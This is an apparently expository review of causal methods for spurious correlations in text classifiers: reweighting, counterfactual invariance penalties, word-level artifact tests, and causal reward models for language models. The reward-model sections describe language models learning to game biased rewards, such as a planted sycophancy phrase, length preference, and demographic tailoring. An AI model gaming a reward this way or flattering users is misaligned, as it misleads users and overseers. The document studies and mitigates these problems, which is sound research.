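| good | bad | 122 | 0.244 | 2.05 | 250 |
| bad | bad | 378 | 0.756 | 0.66 | 250 |

Before weighting, 378 of the 500 reviews that praise the taste have a good rating. After weighting, the figure is 250 out of 500, so the taste remarks alone no longer predict the rating.

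Zhou and Zhu conclude that a classifier trained on balanced data would rely only on the causal features. That holds in the anti-causal beer graph, where weighting leaves the probability of a good rating at 0.9 when the appearance remarks are good, whether the taste remarks are good or bad. It does not hold in the original graph, where the annotator reads the text. There, when the appearance remarks are good, the weighted probability of a good rating is 0.74 if the taste remarks are good and 0.97 if they are bad. A classifier trained with these weights would predict a lower chance of a good rating when the reviewer praises the taste. This happens because the weights depend on both the taste remarks and the rating, so they act like selection on a collider.

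Weights based on P(s | u), the probability of the taste remarks given the brand, avoid this problem, but they require a record of the brand. They break the link between brand and taste remarks and leave the probability at 0.9 in both cases, which agrees with the adjustment formula.

### The Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier

Zhou and Zhu combine weighting with a search for causal features inside the network. Their Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier (CCR) first trains the language model BERT as usual but adds a penalty that discourages the features in its final layer (128 for most datasets) from varying together. It then freezes everything except the last set of weights and retrains those.

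During retraining, CCR switches off one feature at a time and compares the new prediction with the old one. The aim is to favour features with a high probability of being both necessary and sufficient for the label, meaning that the label would be right with the feature and wrong without it. This probability is at least

P(correct label with the feature) − P(correct label without it)

Zhou and Zhu print the second term as the probability of an *incorrect* label without the feature. This must be an error, since a feature with no influence could then score close to 1.

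A more basic problem is that these counterfactuals describe the classifier rather than the beer. If the network relies on taste remarks, switching them off changes its prediction, so they look necessary. The comparison therefore can't separate C from S unless something else has already weakened the correlation, which the weights are meant to do.

The weights depend on groups that CCR has to infer, because it doesn't use labels for the spurious feature. It treats the training examples that the first-stage model classifies correctly as the majority and those it misclassifies as the minority. This works if the errors come from spurious features. In the beer example, a first-stage model that used the appearance remarks perfectly would be wrong only where the annotator's label didn't match them. Giving those reviews as much total weight as the rest would make even the appearance remarks useless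 for predicting the label. Zhou and Zhu acknowledge that the loss stays biased if the estimated propensities are poor.

They tested CCR on four datasets. In CivilComments, the label is toxicity and the spurious feature is a mention of a group such as women or men. In MultiNLI, the spurious feature is negation. Researchers planted the correlations in the other two datasets. One has Yelp reviews rewritten in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway depending on the rating. The other has beer reviews with a rating for palate, in which extra remarks on aroma go with high ratings and extra remarks on appearance go with low ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the percentage of examples classified correctly in whichever combination of label and spurious feature a classifier handles worst.

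| Method | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Yelp | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.4 | 67.9 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 69.3 | 72.6 | 85.8 | 90.0 |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 68.7 | 73.4 | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| CCR | 70.7 | 75.2 | 88.7 | 93.0 |

The two methods in the middle also give extra weight to examples that a first model handled badly. CCR beats them in every comparison, but by only 1 to 3 points, and Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment with a single random seed. CCR had lower overall accuracy than ordinary training on CivilComments (90.0% against 92.6%) and MultiNLI (80.7% against 82.4%), and about the same accuracy on the beer reviews. Group-DRO, which does use group labels, beat CCR on the worst group in MultiNLI, with 77.7% accuracy.

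Zhou and Zhu also tested the components separately on the Yelp data. Weighting alone raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0% to 85.7%, and the search for causal features alone raised it to 85.8%. The penalty that separates the features raised it more, to 86.6%, although it involves no causal reasoning. All three together gave 88.7%. Replacing CCR's weights with those of automatic feature reweighting gave 89.2%, so the formula for the weights doesn't seem to matter much.

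### Naming and measuring the confounder

Researchers have to identify a confounder before they can adjust for it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares several correction methods, all but one of which need a label for the confounder on each example, and it considers only one confounder at a time. *UNMASK* (2026) tries to automate the identification, with one stage that discovers candidate shortcuts in a text classifier and another that verifies them before any correction.

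Errors in measuring the confounder bias the adjusted estimate more than one might expect. Suppose the record of a brand's reputation is wrong one time in ten. Adjusting for the record then gives an estimate of 0.66 for P(Y=1 | do(S=1)), compared with 0.756 without adjustment and a true value of 0.5. A 10% error rate therefore leaves about 60% of the bias in place.

Researchers often have to guess a confounder such as gender from the text. Landeiro and Culotta studied this problem in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017). Errors in the guesses make the link between gender and city look weaker than it is, so adjustment corrects too little. Their method estimates the true correlation from the gender classifier's error rate, then flips guesses until the correlation in the data matches that estimate. With a gender classifier whose F1 was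 0.784, this improved the city predictions by 10 to 15 points in the most extreme cases and came close to the results of adjusting for the true genders. When the gender classifier's F1 fell below about 0.65, the method did worse than adjusting for the uncorrected guesses.

### Missing combinations

The formula also needs P(y | x, u) for every value of the confounder. If no review of a disreputable brand praised the taste, we could not estimate the 0.18 in the beer calculation from the data. This problem is unavoidable with whole texts, because they rarely repeat and so hardly any occurs with every kind of brand. Logistic regression fills the gap by assuming that each word has the same weight whatever the confounder's value, which may be reasonable for "brooklyn".

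A classifier needs variation in the label as well. Landeiro and Culotta's third task in 2016 was to predict from speeches whether a Canadian member of parliament was a Liberal or a Conservative, with membership of the governing party as the confounder. The initial training data came from the 36th Parliament, where every Liberal belonged to the governing party. Governing status therefore predicted the party perfectly, and the words could add nothing to the prediction. The test data came from the 39th Parliament, when the Conservatives were in power. With only five training examples from the new parliament, discarding data to balance the groups beat every other method by 5 to 15 points. Back-door adjustment overtook it once there were 58 such examples.

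Rare combinations cause a milder version of the same problem. In MultiNLI, the 1,521 training examples that combine negation with entailment would each need a weight of about 23 to balance the 67,376 entailment examples without negation. Those 1,521 sentence pairs would then carry half the total weight for entailment, so any peculiarities they share could strongly influence what the classifier learns. Newer methods produce similarly uneven weights. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the species, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports average weights of 6.3 and 10.2 for the two minority groups and 0.3 for the largest group.

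*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that giving examples larger weights does not add variety to the data, and every further confounder divides the data into smaller groups. The paper instead generates the missing examples by changing only the confounding feature.

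## Counterfactual invariance of a classifier

Adjustment and reweighting both work on averages over many texts. Veitch and colleagues start from a single text and ask how it would have read if A, the attribute that should not matter, had been different. Write X(a) for the text the author would have produced had A taken the value a, with all else the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to A if

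f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′ of A

except perhaps in cases that have zero probability.

In the beer example, A (whether the reviewer liked the taste) belongs between the brand and the taste remarks:

S ← A ← U → C → Y

If reviewers always report their opinion of the taste correctly, the earlier probabilities for S also hold for A. If the reviewer had disliked the taste, the review might have read "Pours a clear amber with a lasting head. Tastes thin and sour. Brown bottle." An invariant classifier gives this version the same appearance rating as the original, but that rating can be wrong. A classifier that calls every beer good is also invariant, so invariance can be added to ordinary training as a constraint but can't replace it.

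An editor can sometimes write the counterfactual text X(a′), but reversing the sentiment of a long document without changing anything else is hard. Veitch and colleagues therefore work out what invariance implies for ordinary datasets, which contain one version of each text and a record of A or a proxy for it, such as a star rating for sentiment.

### Dividing the text by causes and effects

A full causal graph of a review would need a variable for its topic, its tone, the quality of its writing and much else. Veitch and colleagues' division by causal role requires only each part's relation to A and to Y. When the text causes the label, there are three parts:

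- The unaffected part is everything A does not influence. In the beer review it contains the remarks on appearance and the brown bottle.
- Another part depends on A but has no influence on Y, like the taste remarks.
- The mixed part depends on A and also influences Y. Suppose a reviewer writes "perfect in every respect" only about beers that both look and taste good. The phrase depends on the reviewer's opinion of the taste, and an annotator can reasonably take it as evidence about the looks.

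In the anti-causal direction, the arrows between the label and the text reverse, so the mixed part is the part that both A and Y influence. In either direction, a classifier is invariant exactly when it uses only the part of the text that A does not affect.

Veitch and colleagues call the association between A and Y purely spurious if Y is independent of the whole text X once A and the unaffected part are known. The taste remarks meet this condition because they contain no information about the appearance rating beyond the reviewer's opinion of the taste. The phrase "Perfect in every respect" can violate it. The condition is narrower than the everyday meaning of "spurious", and Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to decide which other dependencies are unwanted. For example, using a film's genre to predict its rating may make sense in some applications but not others.

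### Three signatures in ordinary data

Since an invariant classifier uses only the unaffected part, its predictions inherit every independence that the unaffected part has. D-separation shows which independences those are. Veitch and colleagues call them signatures of invariance, and they depend on how the data arose:

| How the data arose | Signature of an invariant classifier |
|---|---|
| Anti-causal direction | f(X) independent of A given Y |
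| Causal direction, confounding but no selection | f(X) independent of A |
| Causal direction, selection but no confounding, purely spurious | f(X) independent of A given Y |

In the anti-causal direction, every path from the unaffected part to A runs through Y, and Y is never a collider on it, so conditioning on Y blocks them all. In the anti-causal beer graph, S ← A ← U → Y → C, a classifier that uses only the appearance remarks predicts "good" for 90% of the beers whose looks the reviewer liked, whether or not the reviewer also liked the taste.

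With confounding in the causal direction, the path is

unaffected part → Y ← U → A

and Y is a collider. The path is blocked as long as Y is unknown, so predictions must be independent of A outright. In the example of helpfulness votes, an invariant classifier has to call the same share of favourable and unfavourable reviews helpful. Looking only at reviews with helpful votes would open the path. If such a review has little useful content, its votes probably came from generous book buyers, and book reviews tend to be favourable.

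With selection in the causal direction, the path is

unaffected part → Y → included in the dataset ← A

The dataset contains only selected examples, which opens the path at the collider, and conditioning on Y blocks it again. But conditioning on Y would also open a second path, in which the unaffected part and the mixed part both point into Y. The signature therefore requires a purely spurious association, which rules out the second path. Veitch and colleagues give no signature for data with both confounding and selection in the causal direction.

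In fairness research, where A is a protected attribute such as race or sex, invariance is called counterfactual fairness, independence from A is called demographic parity, and independence from A given Y is called equalized odds. Demographic parity and equalized odds are usually incompatible, and researchers have argued over which to require. On this analysis, the answer depends partly on how the data arose, though Veitch and colleagues leave open whether that is a sound ethical basis for choosing.

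The original beer graph doesn't fit any row of the table, because the brand influences both A and the appearance remarks, while Veitch and colleagues assume that A and the unaffected part have no common cause. A classifier that reads only the appearance remarks is invariant and predicts as well as possible. But it labels the beer good in 82% of reviews by people who liked the taste and 18% of the others. Among beers with a good rating, the figures are 98% and 66%, so both forms of independence fail. Enforcing plain independence from A here would limit accuracy to about 64%, against 90% for the classifier that reads the appearance remarks. Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their paper and describe their procedure as overly conservative in such cases.

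*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives a more general rule, expanding a proof they published with Sejdinovic in 2022. An invariant classifier's predictions are independent of A given any valid adjustment set, meaning any set of variables that gives the true effect of A on the prediction when used in the adjustment formula. All of Veitch and colleagues' signatures follow from this rule. In the original beer graph, the brand's reputation is a valid adjustment set. Among reputable brands, the classifier that reads the appearance remarks predicts "good" 90% of the time, whatever the reviewer thought of the taste. Checking this requires a record of the brand, as back-door adjustment does.

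### Penalties for breaking a signature

To push a classifier towards a signature, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions P and Q:

MMD(P, Q) = the largest value of |E_P[g] − E_Q[g]| over a family of smooth functions g

Each g assigns a number to a prediction, and the distance is the largest gap between its two averages. If the family is rich enough, the distance is zero only when the distributions are identical. For an attribute with two values, the penalties are

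marginal penalty = MMD( P(f(X) | A=0), P(f(X) | A=1) )

conditional penalty = Σ_y MMD( P(f(X) | A=0, Y=y), P(f(X) | A=1, Y=y) )

The marginal penalty suits confounded data in the causal direction, and the conditional penalty suits the other two rows of the table. Training adds the chosen penalty, estimated on each batch and multiplied by a strength λ, to the loss.

The wrong penalty can make a classifier less invariant. In the anti-causal beer graph, a classifier that scores good appearance remarks 1 and bad ones 0 ignores the taste. Its average score is still 0.756 among reviewers who liked the taste and 0.244 among the others, so the marginal penalty is positive. Subtracting 0.512 whenever the review praises the taste makes the two averages equal, but the classifier then rates a beer's appearance lower because of that praise. MMD compares whole distributions and not just averages, but it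 can push training in the same direction.

### Tests on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on the language model BERT. In one experiment they planted the attribute themselves, flipping a coin for each of 100,000 Amazon clothing reviews to choose which of two meaningless suffixes to attach to common words such as "the". The label was whether the review gave four or five stars. They then resampled the reviews so that coin and label matched 30% of the time, which left 13,315 for training. They treat this data as anti-causal, as they do other star ratings.

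Here, swapping the suffixes gives the exact counterfactual text. The conditional penalty reduced accuracy only a little, and with it the swap changed 1.4% of predicted labels. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. A strong marginal penalty also made the predicted probabilities stable, but accuracy was then very low.

For a more natural test, they used the star rating as a stand-in for sentiment and chose two labels that sentiment plausibly does not affect. The first, whether readers found a review helpful, is in the causal direction. The second, whether the product is tagged "Clothing", is anti-causal because the kind of product shapes the review. They again set the match between sentiment and label to 30% in training. To approximate changing the sentiment, they replaced positive adjectives with random negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty reduced the effect of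 this edit on both labels. The marginal penalty increased it on the clothing label, as expected from the beer calculation.

Veitch and colleagues then varied the match between sentiment and label in the test data. Unpenalised classifiers became much less accurate as the correlation reversed, and on helpfulness they did worse than chance once the match reached 80%. The matching penalty made classifiers much more robust, but they did somewhat worse on data like the training data because they no longer exploited the correlation.

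The last test used MultiNLI, with A recording whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. The data is anti-causal because the label came before the hypothesis. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation and only slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did no better than ordinary training. When λ was too large, the classifier gave every example the same answer, and worst-group accuracy dropped to zero.

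The theory correctly predicted the better penalty in each of these experiments, which is good evidence that causal direction matters in practice. The evidence about invariance itself is weaker, because swapping adjectives from a list changes only some of the ways sentiment affects a review, and the only experiment with exact counterfactuals used meaningless suffixes.

### Why a signature does not guarantee invariance

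A classifier can satisfy every signature without being counterfactually invariant, because signatures constrain only the distribution of predictions, not each prediction. Suppose that half the reviews mention a brown bottle and the other half a green one, independently of everything else. A classifier predicts "good" if the review praises the taste and mentions a brown bottle, or criticises the taste and mentions a green one. It predicts "good" half the time, whatever the values of A, Y and U, so it satisfies every signature. But changing the taste remarks from praise to criticism, or from criticism to praise, always reverses its prediction.

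Fawkes and Evans prove that checking more independences can't close this gap. For predictions with two possible values, no set of independences puts any lower limit on how often a prediction stays the same when A changes. Knowing how common each prediction is helps a little. If a classifier predicts "good" for 90% of texts at both values of A, at least 80% of its predictions must stay the same, but if it predicts "good" for half of them, possibly none do.

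The bottle classifier also has no predictive value, so training for accuracy would not favour it. This may be why the penalties reduced sensitivity in practice despite the lack of a guarantee. Veitch and colleagues note that a signature can also mislead if the training data lack some values of A or if the graph omits a common cause of A and the text.

Fawkes and Evans also show that, in models where every variable is discrete, an invariant function almost always uses only variables that A does not influence, directly or indirectly. There are exceptions. For example, suppose X equals 2A plus the result of a coin flip, where A and the coin are each 0 or 1. X depends on A, but whether X is odd or even depends only on the coin. This exception disappears if A even occasionally shifts X by 1 instead of 2.

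An attribute may affect everything an author writes. A reviewer who enjoyed the taste, for example, may also describe the colour and the head more warmly. If the attribute affects every part of the review, the result implies that in almost all such models the only invariant classifiers give every review the same rating. Veitch and colleagues' division of the text still holds, but the unaffected part is empty.

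Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, give graphical criteria under which a conditional independence in observed data is sufficient for invariance. This is compatible with the above because they use a different definition of invariance. According to Fawkes and Evans, Quinzan and colleagues define it by equal distributions, and the bottle classifier can satisfy a definition of that kind while reversing every prediction. Their training method penalises a kernel-based measure of conditional dependence, so it applies to more graphs than Veitch and colleagues consider, but it is computationally demanding. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (also 2022) proposes an alternative that needs a third as many regressions.

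### Shifted data and the worst case

Stability under edits is not the same as accuracy on new data, so Veitch and colleagues prove a theorem to connect them. It covers new data with the same causal graph and the same overall share of each label, in which only the confounder's distribution or the selection of examples has changed. They call such datasets causally compatible. The theorem applies to squared error and cross-entropy loss. It states that the invariant classifier with the lowest loss on the training data also has the lowest loss of any invariant classifier on every causally compatible dataset, if one of these conditions holds:

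1. The data is anti-causal.
2. The data is in the causal direction with no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
3. The data is in the causal direction with no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the confounder's effect on the label simply adds to the effect of the unaffected part.

For anti-causal data, the best invariant classifier is the same across compatible datasets. It outputs the probability of each label given the unaffected part. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends only on how common each label is and on the distribution of the unaffected part given each label, neither of which differs between these datasets.

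In the anti-causal beer graph, when the appearance remarks are good, a classifier that uses both kinds of remark gives a good rating a probability of 0.98 if the review praises the taste and 0.66 if it criticizes the taste. Suppose that in a new selection of reviews, taste and looks disagree as often as they agreed before, and half the ratings are still good. The correct probabilities are then 0.66 with praise and 0.98 with criticism, so this classifier is wrong in both cases. The invariant classifier gives 0.9 regardless of the taste remarks, which is still correct.

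The third condition excludes interactions. It would allow annotators to give reputable brands a fixed bonus, because the effects would add. It would be violated if annotators paid attention to a beer's looks only when the brand was reputable. The relation between remarks and rating would then change with the mix of brands, so a classifier trained on one mix could not be expected to suit another.

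The theorem compares invariant classifiers only with each other, so a classifier that is not invariant may still outperform them all. In the anti-causal direction, for example, the phrase "perfect in every respect" occurs only when the reviewer liked both the taste and the looks, so in every compatible dataset, a review containing it has a good appearance rating. An invariant classifier must ignore the phrase, because the phrase would disappear if the reviewer disliked the taste. If reviews contained nothing else, the invariant classifier could only output the overall share of good ratings.

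Veitch and colleagues show that this cannot happen when the association is purely spurious and no value of A occurs with only one label. Under the theorem's conditions, the best invariant classifier then also has the smallest worst-case loss over all compatible datasets. Any classifier that does better by using the correlation in one dataset does worse in another where the correlation is reversed. Whether the worst case is the right standard depends on how likely such a reversal is.

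### Causal reward models

Developers of large language models train them partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score answers to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. If people tend to choose longer answers, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model will learn to write longer answers. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies Veitch and colleagues' definition to the reward, which should stay the same when an attribute such as length changes.

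Their penalty again uses MMD. For length, they sort answers into bins by length and add up the discrepancies between the rewards in every pair of bins. The unconditional version compares all answers, like the marginal penalty. The conditional version compares preferred answers with each other and rejected answers with each other.

In a test for sycophancy, they put "Yes, you are right." before 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones, then trained Llama-3 8B with each reward model. They counted the test prompts for which all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase:

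| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in every answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

In this data the label influences the phrase, because the researchers planted the phrase after annotators had chosen between answers. If annotators had read the phrase before choosing, that would suggest the unconditional penalty instead. Even a reward based purely on quality would correlate with the phrase, because more of the good answers contain it, and the correlation disappears only among answers with the same label. Veitch and colleagues' theory therefore predicts the conditional penalty's success. The test is narrower than the name "sycophancy" suggests, because the users in these prompts always propose the correct answer. It measures how often a stock phrase appears, not how often the model agrees with a false claim.

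On natural preference data, Wang and colleagues measured discrimination with yes/no decisions about people who differ in age, race or gender. The average discrimination score fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. One would expect this order when annotators read before they choose.

The results on review sentiment are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues selected reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular concept, such as music in film reviews. On Yelp reviews, both penalties reduced the bias and raised accuracy to well over 90%. On film reviews that mention music, the conditional penalty cut the measured bias from 13.49 to 2.86, but accuracy fell from 74% to 56%, not far above guessing between two labels. A model that guesses at random has no bias towards any concept, so the lower bias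 here is not much of an improvement. The unconditional penalty reached 88% accuracy but left a bias of 9.52.

Other causal reward models avoid comparing distributions. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train on edited answers. Some pairs of answers differ in a real quality such as factuality, while others differ mainly in spurious ways and are labeled "tie". *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) strengthens the link between the reward and the intention behind the prompt. It reports a 3.6% accuracy improvement on the RewardBench benchmark for a 9-billion-parameter model.

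### Prompts that differ only in race or gender

A language model's answer is open-ended text, so requiring identical outputs would be too strict. Two people who ask how to save money could receive equally good advice in different words. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the substance, tone and assumptions of the answers have roughly the same distribution when a prompt's mention of race or gender changes.

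They used one language model to generate 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is black or white, or female or male, and another to label the pairs under a policy developed with domain experts. Unlike the reviews in most of Veitch and colleagues' experiments, these texts exist in both versions. The second model labelled 1,737 pairs as invariant, such as requests for cooking instructions, where the answers should match. It labelled 379 as dependent, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers, where the answers should differ. For the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, the answers may match or differ.

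The reward model was biased. Demir and colleagues scored identical answers under both versions of each invariant prompt, and the average reward was 0.243 higher under the white version and 0.236 higher under the male version. Most of this gap does no harm in training, because the training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the others, so a constant bonus for every answer cancels out. However, answers also scored higher under the prompt for which the model had written them, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. This bonus does not cancel out, and it rewards the model for tailoring its answers to each group.

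Demir and colleagues compared four ways of connecting the two versions of a prompt during training:

- Response Matching penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts.
- Reward Symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts, after swapping words such as "she" and "he", and averages the two rewards. An answer that scores 10 and 2 still beats one that scores 5 and 5.
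- Reward Expectation Matching penalises the squared difference between the average rewards under the two prompts.
- Transformed Reward Expectation Matching makes the same comparison but scores both sets of answers under the same prompt.

The transformed version is needed because reward models learn only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every reward under one prompt would not change any of those comparisons, so a difference in average reward between two prompts may mean nothing. The same problem seems to affect Wang and colleagues' penalty, which pools rewards from different prompts. Let q and q′ be the two prompts, t and t′ the answers to them, r the reward and τ the word swap. The transformed penalty is

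½ (E[r(q, t)] − E[r(q, τ(t′))])² + ½ (E[r(q′, t′)] − E[r(q′, τ(t))])²

Any constant attached to a prompt now cancels within each bracket. The penalty is still weaker than Veitch and colleagues' signatures because it compares only averages. Men and women could receive very different advice without triggering the penalty, as long as the reward model gave the same scores to both kinds of advice.

Demir and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on 10,000 prompts that mention no people. The resulting model was unhelpful but treated the groups almost alike. Ordinary GRPO made it more helpful and also more biased. After 1,000 training steps, this version had the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes/no decisions, and the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment. Three language models acting as judges also gave it the lowest scores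 for consistency of substance, tone and assumed ability, and for avoiding irrelevant remarks about race or gender.

All four methods reduced the growth of bias while reaching a similar reward on prompts that mention no people. The judges gave the transformed version the highest scores. None of the methods kept the model as even-handed as it had been before GRPO.

Response Matching did well on multiple-choice benchmarks but worse on open-ended answers. When asked about the role of a change management executive, the model described ordinary management duties if the executive was male, but someone who champions gender inclusion if the executive was female. The two answers began alike and then diverged, although the next-word probabilities were close at each step. On BBQ, another multiple-choice benchmark, even the model trained with ordinary GRPO appeared less biased than before training, so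 a developer who relied on BBQ would have missed the problem.

The judges' scores are noisy. All three judges agreed exactly on 81% of ratings for invariant pairs, but most of those ratings were near the top of the scale, and agreement corrected for chance was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Each judge saw only one answer and had to imagine how it would change for the other group. Demir and colleagues average over many answers, which reduces the noise but would not remove a bias that the judges share.

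Demir and colleagues also trained on a mixture of prompts and applied Reward Symmetrization and the transformed method only to invariant pairs. The judges found that answers to dependent prompts kept their quality, while ordinary GRPO made them worse. But the DiscrimEval gap grew as large as under ordinary GRPO, and the transformed method did worse than ordinary GRPO on questions where the groups should be treated differently. Labelling prompts as invariant or dependent also involves contestable judgements about when race or gender should matter. To avoid presenting those judgements as ground truth, Demir and colleagues plan to release the prompt pairs without their evaluation rubrics or data splits.

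## Uninformative, irrelevant and necessary features

Testing a classifier for invariance requires first deciding which attributes should not matter, which is harder than it seems for single words. Suppose that in a collection of restaurant reviews, "pizza" is correlated with praise and "not" with complaints, and consider the sentence "The pizza was not delicious". It seems right for a sentiment classifier to rely on "delicious" but not on "pizza". The word "not" is less clear, because researchers routinely list negation words among the spurious features of natural language inference, yet readers need the "not" to understand this sentence.

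In statistics and most of the sciences, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the amount of light at night, which are correlated because of the phase of the moon. Language researchers use the term in several other ways. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) lists correlations that exist for no apparent reason, correlations that fail in new contexts, and all correlations between a single word and a label.

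### Every correlation with a single word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, defend the strictest usage, in which every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. Their argument is that the meaning of a sentence comes from how its words combine. "Amazing" appears in praise, but also after "not", in sarcasm and in metaphors, and a competent speaker would not judge a review from that word alone. If "amazing" predicts a positive label, this tells us what reviewers tend to write, not how language expresses sentiment. Gardner and colleagues therefore define a competency problem as a task in which each feature, taken alone, leaves all the labels equally likely:

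P(Y = y | feature) = 1 / (number of labels)

All the information about the label is then in combinations of features. They accept that a developer who only wants accurate sentiment labels should use the word "amazing". Their definition is for researchers who want to build or test a system that understands language.

Real datasets depart from this ideal, and Gardner and colleagues model the departure as rejection. Imagine someone who draws texts from an unbiased source, where half of the texts with "amazing" are positive, but discards each negative text containing the word with probability r. For every positive text, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the share of positive texts among those with "amazing" becomes

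1 / (1 + 1 − r) = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6%. Collecting more data in the same way leaves it at 52.6% and only makes it easier to tell from chance. To detect such departures, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. If "amazing" occurs 100 times, a share of 52.6% gives a z of 0.5, which is unremarkable. The same share over 10,000 occurrences gives 5.3, which is very unlikely to be chance. Larger datasets therefore contain more detectable artifacts, even if their builders are no more biased.

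For SNLI, p₀ is a third. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words and divided their significance level of 1% by that number, which gives a threshold of about z = 5. A word that occurs 100 times crosses the threshold if 57% of its occurrences have the same label, but one that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%. Ranking words by pointwise mutual information, as Gururangan and colleagues did, finds only words with an extreme share of one label. The z-test flagged many more words, including "for" and "to" as signs of a neutral pair and "there" and "near" as signs of entailment. Researchers still use the z-test to check new datasets. *ToMATO* (2025), a benchmark of whether language models can work out what characters think and feel, had the fewest word-level correlations of the four benchmarks compared.

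A statistically significant correlation may still be too weak to affect a classifier. To check, Gardner and colleagues took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest z for each label. They gave a classifier trained on SNLI each word as one sentence of the pair and left the other sentence empty. Compared with the low-z words, the high-z words raised the predicted probability of their label by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a much smaller dataset, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. The classifiers had evidently learned the correlations. But when a single word is the only input, past frequencies are the best basis for a guess, so the result does not show that the classifiers misuse these words in full sentences. Gardner and colleagues also warn that the one-word inputs are unnatural.

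Gardner and colleagues' own data also include a correlation that they don't consider an artifact. They applied the test to prepositional phrases, where the task is to decide whether a phrase belongs to a verb ("ate spaghetti with forks") or to a noun ("ate spaghetti with meatballs"). When the verb is "have" and the preposition is "of", the phrase almost always belongs to the noun. They exempt this pair because English grammar all but requires that reading. The exemption seems right, but it comes from knowing English, not from the test.

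### Pizza, sushi and negation

Eisenstein objects to giving all single-word correlations the same status. He makes his case with a small grammar that generates reviews of two dishes. Each sentence has a subject, a verb and an adjective, and the sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective. The grammar chooses the dish and the intended sentiment together, with these probabilities:

| | Positive | Negative |
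|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α) / 4 | (1 − α) / 4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α) / 4 | (1 + α) / 4 |

The generative process then generates the words. With probability β₊, a positive sentence combines a plain verb with a favourable adjective ("was delicious"); otherwise, it combines a negated verb with an unfavourable adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). With probability β₋, a negative sentence combines a plain verb with an unfavourable adjective ("was disappointing"); otherwise, it combines a negated verb with a favourable adjective ("wasn't delicious").

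Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment of such a sentence. Adding or removing the negation always reverses it, and so does exchanging a favourable adjective for an unfavourable one. These facts hold whatever the values of α, β₊ and β₋, but what each part reveals about the sentiment depends entirely on those values. The last three columns give the probability that a sentence is positive if all we know about it is one part:

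| α | β₊ | β₋ | "Pizza" | Negated verb | Favourable adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.83 |

When α is not 0, the dish is informative even though the sentiment is invariant to it. The taste remarks in the beer review are a feature of this kind, and setting α to 0.512 would reproduce their correlation with the appearance rating exactly. A feature can also be uninformative even though the label depends on it. If β₊ = β₋, negation is equally common in positive and negative sentences, so it is uninformative. If β₊ = 1 − β₋, the adjective is uninformative. When β₊ and β₋ are both ½, neither negation nor the adjective is informative by itself. A negated verb then meets the definition of plain noise, even though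 deleting the negation reverses the label.

A dataset built from this grammar is a competency problem only if α = 0 and β₊ = β₋ = ½, which means that half of all sentences contain a negation. Real reviews are far from meeting these conditions, but few people would call them biased for that reason. Gardner and colleagues attribute single-word correlations to bias and priming among the people who create the data, but Eisenstein shows that ordinary language can produce them without either. A larger grammar would add more conditions, so he expects fully uninformative words to be extremely rare.

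He also argues that some of the correlations are more likely to last than others. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. How often people write things tends to vary between settings, while the meanings of words are fairly stable. The most worrying features are therefore informative ones to which the label is invariant, such as "pizza".

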